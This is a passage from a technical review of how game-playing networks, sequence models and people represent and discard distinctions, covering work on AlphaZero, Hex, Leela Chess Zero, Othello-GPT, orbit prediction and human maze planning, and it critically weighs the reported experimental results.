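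A probe can also score well on a concept that correlates with winning when the network stores only who is winning. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, collected 100,000 positions in which the player to move was clearly better and 100,000 in which that player was clearly worse. The player was ahead in material in 61.5% of the first set and 5.5% of the second. If a layer stored only a single bit, whether the player is winning, a probe that answered "ahead in material" whenever the bit was on would be right for 92% of the positions with a material lead and 71% of those without one. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 81%, though including closely balanced positions would lower that figure. A score of about 80% for a concept of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a network stores anything beyond the value of the position.

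### Room to spare

A network can also carry information it does not use. Each square of a chessboard is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so about 240 bits are enough to record any arrangement, and each layer of AlphaZero's chess network has ample room for this in its 16,384 numbers. Each block adds its output to its input, so earlier information persists unless a later block cancels it. McGrath and colleagues found simple facts about the board in the activations throughout the network.

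AlphaZero is thus bounded by how much it can compute from the board, not by how much of the board it can store. With this much room, the network has little need to drop any distinction before its last layers, so those are a better place to look for forgetting. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) found that piece identity was harder to read in the part of AlphaZero that computes the value, which is consistent with this explanation.

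A more recent result does too, although the researchers interpret it differently. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They looked for six strategic concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. In the early layers, their best probe was right about 80 to 85% of the time on well-defined concepts. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to 50 to 65%. They conclude that the network drifts from human-like towards "alien" thinking as it gets closer to choosing a move.

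A less dramatic explanation is that the late layers only have to produce a move. Once the network has computed how a knight outpost affects that move, it no longer needs to represent the outpost. Similarly, a human player's decision to put the knight on f5 doesn't contain the reasons for it.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the concepts in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. Probes fitted on ordinary chess were less accurate there, with losses for the best method ranging from 4 points for control of the centre to 11 points for knight outposts (from 83.6% to 72.4%). They interpret this as evidence that the network memorised patterns. A probe fitted only on Chess960 positions did no better on outposts, at 72.5%, so a change in the concept's direction probably doesn't fully explain the drop. But that probe had at most 240 positions to learn from, so the comparison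 is weak. The network also learned from Stockfish's evaluations and plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, so its failures there are weak evidence about AlphaZero.

### Using a concept in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used the game of Hex to test both whether probes can detect a concept in AlphaZero's network and whether the program plays in line with it. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The simplest concept is the bridge, two stones of the same color with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

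Lovering and colleagues studied nine such patterns in an AlphaZero agent for a 9 × 9 board. For the probes, they generated 2,500 boards per pattern and scattered the pattern's stones in the negative examples. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way. The scrambled boards contain the same information but no meaningful shapes. A concept's selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on scrambled ones.

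The test of whether the agent could use a pattern had 100 boards for each pattern. In the tests of helpful patterns such as the bridge, the opponent attacks the pattern, and the agent loses unless it replies correctly. By the end of training, the agent could use all of the helpful patterns to win.

Tests of the agent's play and probes of its network gave different results in several cases. The agent's play started to improve before the probe results did. This is possible because the search can find the reply to an attack on a bridge by trying out moves, so the program can act on a distinction that its network does not yet represent. Training then teaches the network to imitate the search, and the probes can detect the pattern.

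Ladders, a kind of running fight along the edge of the board, had low selectivity even though the agent handled them well. The probes also found ladders easily on scrambled boards, perhaps because edge patterns come in fewer arrangements, so low selectivity here does not mean that the concept is missing.

The probes detected a pattern best in the final layers when it was already connected to the edges, so that using it would win at once. When the same pattern appeared in the middle of an undecided game, they detected it best in the middle layers. One would expect this if the last layers hold mainly the information needed to choose the next move.

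Lovering and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their tests of play. In every test of a helpful pattern, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so an agent that only follows the rule "block the winning chain" might pass them all. The researchers also did not alter the activations to see whether the play changed.

### Wasted moves

The agent did worst with dead cells, empty cells that cannot affect the result whichever player fills them. A person who understands this concept never plays in them. The probes detected it less well than the other concepts, and at the end of training the agent still made pointless moves in 25% of the tests.

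The agent can take more moves than it needs to win because its reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, however long the game takes. In one position where it was certain to win, most of its moves had estimated values above 0.98, and it took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. A discount factor below 1 would make faster wins worth more. MoHex, an older Hex program, finishes quickly because its programmers wrote a rule for doing so.

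This small failure may be more informative about human concepts than all the successes. People named the bridge, the pin and the bishop pair because they help win games, and AlphaZero was trained to win games. Nayebi's theorem suggests that two learners facing the same tests will share some distinctions. The overlap in chess is a good example, but it gives little reason to expect a learner to keep a distinction that people care about for other reasons. A minor distinction of this kind, which the agent ignores, is between finishing a won game promptly and dragging it out.

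Hex would also allow a cleaner test of forgetting. Two boards that differ only in the colour of a stone in a dead cell have the same value and the same winning moves, so an ideal abstraction merges them. If a probe can still recover that stone's colour from the last layer, the network retains information it could discard without loss.

### Features that nobody named beforehand

A probe can find only the concepts that someone chose to test for. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead found features in the network first and then worked out what they represented. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that, like AlphaZero, learned from self-play. For each layer, they trained a replacement that imitates the original but has many units, called features, only a few of which can be active at once. They then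 looked at the squares where a feature was most active, wrote a rule for when it is active, and checked the rule on other positions. They measured precision, the share of the feature's activations that satisfy the rule, and recall, the share of cases satisfying the rule in which the feature is active.

| What the feature seems to respond to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
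| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A square of the same colour as the one under the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |

The simple features match human concepts exactly. The mate feature covers only a tenth of mating threats, and a third of its activations are for something else. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to several features splitting one human concept among them. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the imperfect precision. The last feature is easy to describe, but chess players have no common word for it. Lin and colleagues chose these examples because they could interpret them, so the table doesn't show how much of the network people can understand. However, three chess players rated the features of one type 4.15 out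 of 5 for consistency, compared with 2.05 for the network's ordinary neurons.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these features by switching them off and watching the move probabilities. In one position White can give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the low probability of the checkmate to features that overrate the defensive role of a white pawn. The concepts involved in this mistake all have names in ordinary chess language, and the fault lies in how much weight the network gives them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a related fault in Leela, in which learned preferences override the result of looking ahead. Go networks also carry human concepts, and according to *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), their activations can predict which terms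 human commentators will use.

Press and Golubev looked for nameable distinctions that explain the engine's choices, without examining its internals. They had language models write short programs that test a position for a motif, such as a dangerous passed pawn. A good motif should be present in positions that follow the engine's best move, and absent both after a weaker move and after a later mistake in the best move's line. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across these three cases. When asked for motifs directly, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% on average. When it first built a library of motifs that had worked on thousands of other positions, it scored 29.6%, the best result of eight models.

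These scores are hard to interpret, because answering at random for each position would average about 35%. A motif that is present everywhere or nowhere scores zero, which pulls the averages down. Choosing the best motif from all eight models in hindsight gave 66%, so a single nameable distinction often separates good positions from bad ones fairly well, even allowing for some luck in the choice. Fifteen titled players preferred the library's explanations in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference may be due to chance.

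### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack. They compared the line of play that its search chose in a position with a line it rejected, and looked for a direction in the activations along which positions in the chosen line scored higher. As with the probes, they favoured directions that use few activations. They pushed the activations along such a direction to check that it affected the network's play.

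Most directions found this way are useless to a student, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they picked positions in which a concept was especially strong and trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on the stronger version's moves there. They kept the concept only if the student then did better on other positions of the same kind, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

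Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

The gains are encouraging but uncertain. An improvement of 6 points is one more puzzle out of sixteen. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to go up or down, all four would still improve one time in sixteen. No comparison group studied other AlphaZero games, so the players may have learned a general lesson, such as that the right answer in these puzzles is often a quiet move they would normally reject. In the version published two years later, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) describe the study as preliminary and small, and note that all four players were current or former world champions. Less skilled players might learn nothing from the same puzzles.

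If the gains are real, people can learn some of the distinctions that AlphaZero keeps and that were missing from human chess. It is less clear whether these have become human concepts. By Freiesleben's definition, somebody has to be able to communicate about a concept as well as use it, and the grandmasters learned theirs from positions and moves, without a name or a rule to pass on.

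## Sequence models trained on Othello games and planetary orbits

AlphaZero learned which distinctions to keep by playing to win, but a sequence model has no reward. Given the beginning of a sequence, such as the first moves of a game, it assigns a probability to each possible next item. Training raises the probability of the item that came next in the data, so even details that no reward depends on, like the vase at c = 0, can matter.

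### Histories with the same future

A predictor loses nothing by merging two histories that are predictively equivalent, meaning that their futures have the same odds whatever the agent does. With h and h′ for the histories, a for actions, y for observations and t for the present, the condition is

$$\Pr(y_{t:t+L}\mid h,\,a_{t:t+L})=\Pr(y_{t:t+L}\mid h',\,a_{t:t+L})\qquad\text{for all }y,\;a\text{ and }L$$

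If a learner only observes, this relation doesn't include actions. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on predicting chaotic systems, uses the relation to build a model with one state for each class of equivalent histories. The version of the model that includes actions is called the ε-transducer.

Two histories can give the same odds for the next item without being equivalent. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives 0 and 1 equal odds. So does an observer who has just seen 0 and then 1, because a random digit must come next. But the second observer knows that the digit after the random one will be 0.

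Many different models can make the same predictions. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) proves that they all reduce to the same model, the ε-transducer, provided an agent could compute them in real time, meaning that a model's state contains no information about the future beyond what the past supplies. A model that predicts correctly cannot assign the same state to histories that require different predictions, so it must make at least the distinctions that the ε-transducer makes. Any further distinctions never affect a prediction. Bisimulation, applied here to observations instead of rewards, merges states that differ only in these ways, which leaves the ε-transducer, up to the names of its states.

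The real-time condition matters. Suppose three buttons set a coin to land heads 20%, 50% or 80% of the time on its next toss. No two settings behave alike, so bisimulation merges none of them. But a simulator could drop the 50% setting by choosing one of the other two at random whenever someone presses that button, since heads would still come up half the time. An agent can't save memory this way because it never sees which setting the simulator chose, so it needs a third state to represent "equally likely to be either".

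Allowing negative probabilities can make a model even smaller. The 80% setting equals twice the 50% setting minus the 20% setting, since 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. Rosas and colleagues show that if a model may use negative weights, one can always shrink it to the smallest possible number of states, which is not true of ordinary models. But nobody can run a simulation that enters a state with probability −1, or explain what that state stands for. Rosas and colleagues conclude that people who build simulated worlds for testing AI agents must choose between efficiency and interpretability. The ε-transducer is larger, but it shows exactly what an agent could learn from its observations.

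### Five positions on a line

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained sequence models on random walks along a line of five positions. The walker starts at the left end. At each step it goes left, stays or goes right, choosing at random among the moves that do not run into a wall. The training data contain only the list of moves.

| Position | Legal next moves | Chance of two lefts in a row | Chance of two rights in a row |
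|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | left, stay, right | 0 | 1/9 |
| 3 | left, stay, right | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 4 | left, stay, right | 1/9 | 0 |
| 5 | left, stay | 1/6 | 0 |

Positions 2, 3 and 4 give the same odds for the next move, but they differ in how soon the walker can meet a wall, and looking two steps ahead is enough to tell them apart. Predictive equivalence therefore keeps all five positions distinct, while the legality of the next move depends only on whether the walker is at the left end, at the right end or in between.

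A model that stored only these three groups would soon make mistakes, because after a step left from the middle group it could not predict whether another step left was legal. Training a network only to predict the next item can therefore teach it about the whole future. Shai and colleagues explain that a difference that does not affect the next item may affect a later one, which a network that has discarded the difference will predict badly.

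How long a network must store the position depends on its design. A recurrent network reads one move at a time and must carry forward whatever it will need later. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can use all the earlier moves at every step. It can therefore recompute the position each time, as 1 plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts, use it to find the legal moves, and then discard it.

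### Boards and beliefs inside trained networks

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. Small two-layer networks used as probes could read the colour of each square from the model's activations with an error of 1.7%, but linear probes did badly.

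Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6% when pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of "black" and "white". Swapping all the colours and the player to move leaves the legal continuations unchanged, so the two positions are predictively equivalent, and the "mine" and "yours" labels describe them identically.

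They also showed that the network uses this board. In 1,000 positions they added a probe's direction to the activations to change the colour of one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it.

However, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where probes could read the whole board correctly. This makes sense because fewer disc colours affect which moves are legal as the game goes on. When one empty square is left, the colours of the other 63 discs affect only whether either player can move there. A person still cares about those colours because they decide who wins, but the list of moves does not record the winner.

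*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of artificial games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates ranged from 2.8% to 6.2%. The models' final-layer activations also matched one another closely, which Yuan and Søgaard take as strong evidence that all the models had learned the board. But a network's final layer prepares its next prediction, so the activations could also match because the models all predict legal moves.

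Shai and colleagues tested the theory more directly, on artificial sources for which they could calculate the ideal predictor's belief state, which is the probability it assigns to each hidden state of the source given everything seen so far. For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear map from a small transformer's activations reproduced that pattern.

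A second source produced two random bits followed by a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. It has 36 belief states, and the network represented them differently even though many give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between its representations closely followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), and differences in next-bit odds much less closely (R² = 0.31). The pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers, and not in the last layer alone.

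In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) moved this test closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, switching occasionally between them according to a known random rule. A new transformer with 110 million parameters then trained on the text. A linear probe of the new transformer identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the writing model and the rule. The probe accounted for about half of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.49). A control network, trained on text in which the directions changed by a different rule, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore reflects recognising the eight directions, and only the difference of 0.08 can be credited to learning how they follow one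 another.

### The inductive bias probe

All of these experiments look for a state inside the network. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network also generalises by that state when it learns something new from a few examples. Their inductive bias probe works as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses the states that the network ought to have learned, such as the five positions on the line.
2. A program gives each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, and labels 100 sequences according to the state they end in.
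3. A copy of the network trains on these 100 examples and then labels other sequences.
4. The program repeats this with 100 different sets of labels and compares the answers for pairs of sequences.

If the examples contain no sequence that ends in position 4, neither label is wrong for that position, so the probe measures consistency instead of accuracy. The first score, for respecting the state, increases with how often the network gives the same label to two sequences in the same state. The second, for distinguishing states, increases with how often it gives different labels to two sequences in different states. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always gives the same label scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while one that answers at random scores roughly 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

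| Network | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes states | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, not trained on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

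After training on moves, all five networks almost always predicted legal ones, but none came close to perfect scores. On the line, the four that carry a running memory from move to move all scored higher than the transformer, as one would expect if the transformer recomputes the position at each step. This pattern did not appear in Othello.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group situations by their legal next moves. To test this, they computed the second score separately for situations with the same legal moves and situations with different ones. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 when different boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when their legal moves differed. The other four networks also scored lower when the legal moves were the same, as did all five on the line.

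A network that merely confused neighbouring positions would produce the same gap, because positions on the line that share their legal moves are closer together, on average 1.3 steps apart compared with 2.3 for other pairs. Othello boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained a Mamba network to draw the board. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the board it drew frequently matched those on the real one.

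The last row of the table is a reason not to rely too heavily on the scores. Learning to predict Othello moves left the transformer's first score almost unchanged and lowered its second from 0.84 to 0.62, so by these scores the network gained nothing from learning the game. But when Vafa and colleagues trained five networks to answer three real questions about the board, all five did better on every question if they had first been trained on moves. The transformer's accuracy at telling which colour had more discs rose from 75% to 96%.

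The tables from Vafa and colleagues imply that networks with better scores did worse on these questions, although the paper says they did better and reports correlations of up to 0.97 without giving their signs. Across the ten networks, trained and untrained, the correlation between the combined score and accuracy on a question about the edge squares is about −0.96. Much of this is due to one untrained network that labelled sequences almost at random, which improves the second score. The probe shows that the networks fail to extend arbitrary labels board by board, but it is a poor guide to whether they can use the information they have about the board.

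### How a network can contain the board and not generalise by it

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) best connects the two sets of findings. It trained small transformers on walkers that had to reach a given square of a grid after exactly 20 steps. In one version, obstacles gave three squares identical odds for the next step but different futures. Just after the stage that gathers information from earlier moves, the activations contained the walker's position and the elapsed time, in nearly the same form for every version of the task. Near the output, they followed the odds for the next step instead. Recurrent networks predicted equally well without separating the two stages.

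If Othello networks work in the same way, changing a network's internal representation of the board will change the moves it predicts, because later layers compute the moves from that representation. Fine-tuning on a few examples may still follow the groups that are most prominent near the output, which are the ones that matter for the next move.

However, Othello-GPT still contains the board just before the last layer, where Nanda and colleagues could read 99.5% of squares correctly. The amount of supervision probably matters too. Their probes needed around 100,000 examples, each labelled with the correct board, to find the right directions. The inductive bias probe supplies 100 examples with arbitrary labels, so it is more likely to pick up whatever stands out.

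When Vafa and colleagues used 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer got better at distinguishing different boards but worse at treating different routes to the same board alike. Its score for the first rose to 0.85, while its score for the second fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It was given the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones with an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach because planets move little between readings, but the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planets don't move.

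The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. To see what law the predictions followed, the researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, three of which did not involve distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when it was run on predictions from a simple comparison program that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

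Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same trained network. If its predictions follow no simple formula, the search will fit chance features of each sample and return a different formula every time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the network contains five different laws, though it is good evidence that the network did not generalise by Newton's law.

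The test also depends on a planet's own mass, which affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. Two planets of different mass on the same orbit are therefore predictively equivalent for practical purposes, and a perfect predictor could ignore the difference. The researchers partly made up for this by including two correct forces from each test orbit in the training data. The missing mass cannot be the whole explanation, because the network also failed in two versions of the test that avoid the problem. In one, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass no longer mattered. In the other, two bodies of similar mass visibly pulled each other around.

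A smaller version of the test used three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path and the size of the force at 10 of 450 points, with no hint that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and these models are now well behind the best ones.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. In its internal representation, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

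Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The network's representations depended on how many past positions it was given. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from them.

| Positions the network can see | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
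| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the natural way to predict the next one is to continue in a straight line and add a correction for the pull of the star. For positions x and a short time step Δt, this is approximately

$$x_{i+1}\approx 2x_i-x_{i-1}+F\,\Delta t^2$$

where F is the force per unit of mass. A network that predicts well from so little data has to compute something very close to F. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve, as Kepler did, and this gave more accurate predictions over long periods.

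The remedy would not transfer directly to the original data. Liu and colleagues used the same star in every system, so two positions were enough. In the original data the star's mass varied tenfold, so a network would need at least a third position to infer how strongly the star pulls. They also relied on probes for evidence, which do not show that the network would apply the force to a new task.

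Predictive equivalence does not favour either Newton's description of a planet's state (its position and velocity) or Kepler's (its ellipse and where the planet is on it). Around a star of known mass, each description determines the other. The ε-transducer is unique only up to the names of its states, so a network can store the same state in either form.

The two descriptions differ in how well they generalize to other situations, and recorded orbits may not test this difference. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares Newton's inverse-square attraction with a spring-like force that grows with distance. If both have strength 1 at distance 1, a planet that starts there at speed 1 follows exactly the same circle under either law, so watching its orbit cannot distinguish them. If the planet instead starts at rest at distance 2, the inverse-square force pulls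 it with strength 1/4 and the spring-like force with strength 2. After 0.4 units of time, it is at distance 1.98 under the first law and 1.84 under the second.

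## People planning routes through mazes

The networks in the previous cases learned their distinctions over long training and then applied the same ones to every new input, but people can change what they keep track of from one minute to the next. Someone crossing a living room to the window pays attention to the sofa in the way and ignores the lamp behind it, and may do the opposite on the way to the kitchen. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* whether people make these choices as well as a planner with limited capacity could.

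### Paying for each obstacle

Their theory is called value-guided construal. A construal is a simplified version of a problem that includes only some of its parts. In a maze the parts are obstacles, and each obstacle amounts to a rule φ: anyone who tries to move into it stays where they are. A person who includes the set C of these rules plans with the transition probabilities

$$P_C(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{\phi\in C}\phi(s'\mid s,a)$$

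where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and arrives at π_C, the best policy for the simplified maze. The person then has to follow that policy in the real maze, where its expected return from the start is U(π_C). The best construal is the one with the highest value of representation:

$$\mathrm{VOR}(C)=U(\pi_C)-|C|$$

where |C| is the number of obstacles included. Every step costs 1 until the person reaches the goal, so an obstacle is worth including only if leaving it out would cost more than one step. (Rate-distortion theory makes a similar trade, but counts bits instead of objects.)

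Suppose the goal is six squares straight ahead, but a barrier blocks the direct route and going around either end takes ten steps. There is also a block in a far corner. A person who leaves the barrier out when planning will try to walk straight through it and push against it forever. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ho and colleagues used, the total penalty for doing this is 100, compared with 9.6 for taking ten steps.

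| Obstacles included | Return in the real maze | Cost of representing them | Value of representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Barrier | −9.6 | 1 | −10.6 |
| Corner block | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| Both | −9.6 | 2 | −11.6 |

The best construal includes only the barrier. Ho and colleagues allow for some noise by making the probability of each construal proportional to exp(VOR/0.1), so the corner block has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being included.

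If an added block closes the gap at the left end of the barrier, the best route goes round the right end and never comes near the block. But a person who knows only about the barrier is as likely to go left as right, and will get stuck if they go left. The construal with only the barrier is worth about −56, while the one with both the barrier and the block is worth −11.6. An obstacle can therefore be worth representing even if it is far from the path the person takes.

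The formula evaluates a construal only by the behaviour it leads to. In the vase example with c = 0.05, the robot should rush in both vase states, so a planner of this kind would leave the vase out, just as the π* grouping merges the two states. The planner also acts as if an omitted object did not exist, so a person who leaves the vase out of a construal plans for a room without a vase, and rushes. The forgetful robot at c = 0.5 was instead careful around all of the vases, because it knew that half of them were whole.

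### What people remembered

In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes on an 11 × 11 grid. Every maze had the same black cross in the middle and seven blue obstacles in new positions. After each maze, the program highlighted each obstacle in turn and asked how aware of it the person had been. Ho and colleagues had registered their predictions in advance. When the predicted probability of including an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, reported awareness was 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was about 0.11 for 162 other people, who had to plan the whole route beforehand because the obstacles vanished after the first step.

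To test whether people just remember whatever they walk past, Ho and colleagues designed four more mazes with critical obstacles, which matter to the plan but are far from the best path, like the left-hand block. After each maze, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been there. The odds of a correct answer were nearly twice as high when the prediction was one standard deviation higher. In two further experiments, with 167 and 179 people, each obstacle stayed hidden until the person moved the mouse over it. The odds that a person would look at an obstacle roughly doubled with the same increase in the prediction.

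Two control groups saw the same mazes without planning routes. One group looked at them while waiting for a red dot to appear, and the other followed markers along a path that an earlier participant had taken. Adjusting for these groups' answers reduced the theory's effect on recall accuracy only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.58 in log-odds. But it reduced the effect on reported awareness in the critical mazes from 0.175 to 0.054, so about two thirds of that effect could come from looking at a maze or following a path. The recall test is therefore better evidence for the theory than the awareness reports.

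Ho and colleagues also compared the theory with ten rival predictors, including two search algorithms that detect obstacles only by running into them. They put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time. The table shows how much worse the fit became after each removal, measured by AIC, a standard score that penalises unnecessary predictors.

| What they measured | Loss without value-guided construal | Loss without its best rival | Best rival |
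|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, first mazes | 499 | 1,080 | Distance from the path walked |
| Looking with the mouse, first mazes | 292 | 163 | Distance from the best path |
| Recall accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | 6 | Distance from the path walked |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 | Distance from the path walked |
| Looking with the mouse, critical mazes | 181 | 94 | Overlap with the route in an empty maze |

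In the first mazes, distance from the path taken predicted awareness better than the theory did. The theory's advantage is clearest in the critical mazes, which separate relevance from proximity to the path.

### Simulating first and simplifying along the way

Value-guided construal defines the best simplification without explaining how anyone finds it. Ho and colleagues computed it by trying every combination of obstacles. With seven obstacles that means making 128 plans and testing each in the full maze, which is far more work than planning once with all seven. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a cheaper process:

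1. The person starts with only the goal, the dot and the central cross in mind, and imagines following a route.
2. Before each imagined step, they check the real maze for an obstacle in the next square.
3. If they find one, they add it to the construal and plan again from there.
4. They gradually forget obstacles that have not mattered for a while.

In the example, this person always discovers the barrier but discovers the left-hand block only if the imagined route goes left, whereas value-guided construal always includes that block.

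Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data from Ho's experiments. For recall, their model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.95, against 0.93 for value-guided construal. The two models' predictions correlated with each other at 0.95, so these mazes hardly distinguish them. The gap was wider for where people looked with the mouse, at 0.88 against 0.65 in the first mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 in the critical ones. That comparison inherently favours the new model, though, because people can't know which hidden obstacles matter before uncovering them.

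A better test used a ball falling through a set of bumpers. Fifty people predicted which of five buckets it would land in, then tried to recall where particular bumpers had been. Some bumpers were certain to deflect the ball, but it would almost certainly have landed in the same bucket without them. Others had only about an even chance of being hit, but changed the result if they were. People had better recall of the bumpers that were certain to be hit, although value-guided construal predicts that they would drop those and keep the ones that could change the result. Their recall correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model and at −0.65 with value-guided construal.

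So people keep more than a task needs. This is understandable, because a person can't know that a bounce makes no difference to the result until they have imagined it. Memory afterwards may also reflect what a person considered along the way, not only what they relied on in the end. But memory depends on imagining the ball's path, not just on looking. In a control experiment, people remembered a shape less well if they knew the ball would pass straight through it.

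Both tasks suit the just-in-time model because only the dot or the ball moves, and other objects matter only when it reaches them. Chen and colleagues suggest that in familiar places, such as their home town, people may use past experience to choose useful landmarks before they imagine any route.

### A spotlight on part of the maze

Visual attention adds another constraint. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reanalysed the awareness ratings from two of Ho's experiments and added a new experiment, in which 35 people planned while an eye tracker checked that they kept looking at the centre. People who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, even after the researchers adjusted for how relevant each obstacle was. The original theory also fitted better when the relevant obstacles were all on one side, left or right, than when they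 were on both sides.

The researchers then averaged each obstacle's predicted relevance with that of its neighbours up to three squares away, to model attention as a spotlight too wide to pick out one obstacle. This improved the fit in all three data sets, by 85, 203 and 71 points of BIC, a score similar to AIC. In the new experiment, the gain came entirely from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides, and the original theory fit better by 42 points in one-sided mazes.

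The spotlight amends value-guided construal more than it competes with it, because it blurs the theory's predictions without replacing them. People also finished faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the theory, which is more awkward for it. The researchers suggest that other features of the mazes affect both speed and awareness. If so, the construal that the formula scores highest may not be the one that helps people most in practice.

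### Working out what someone noticed

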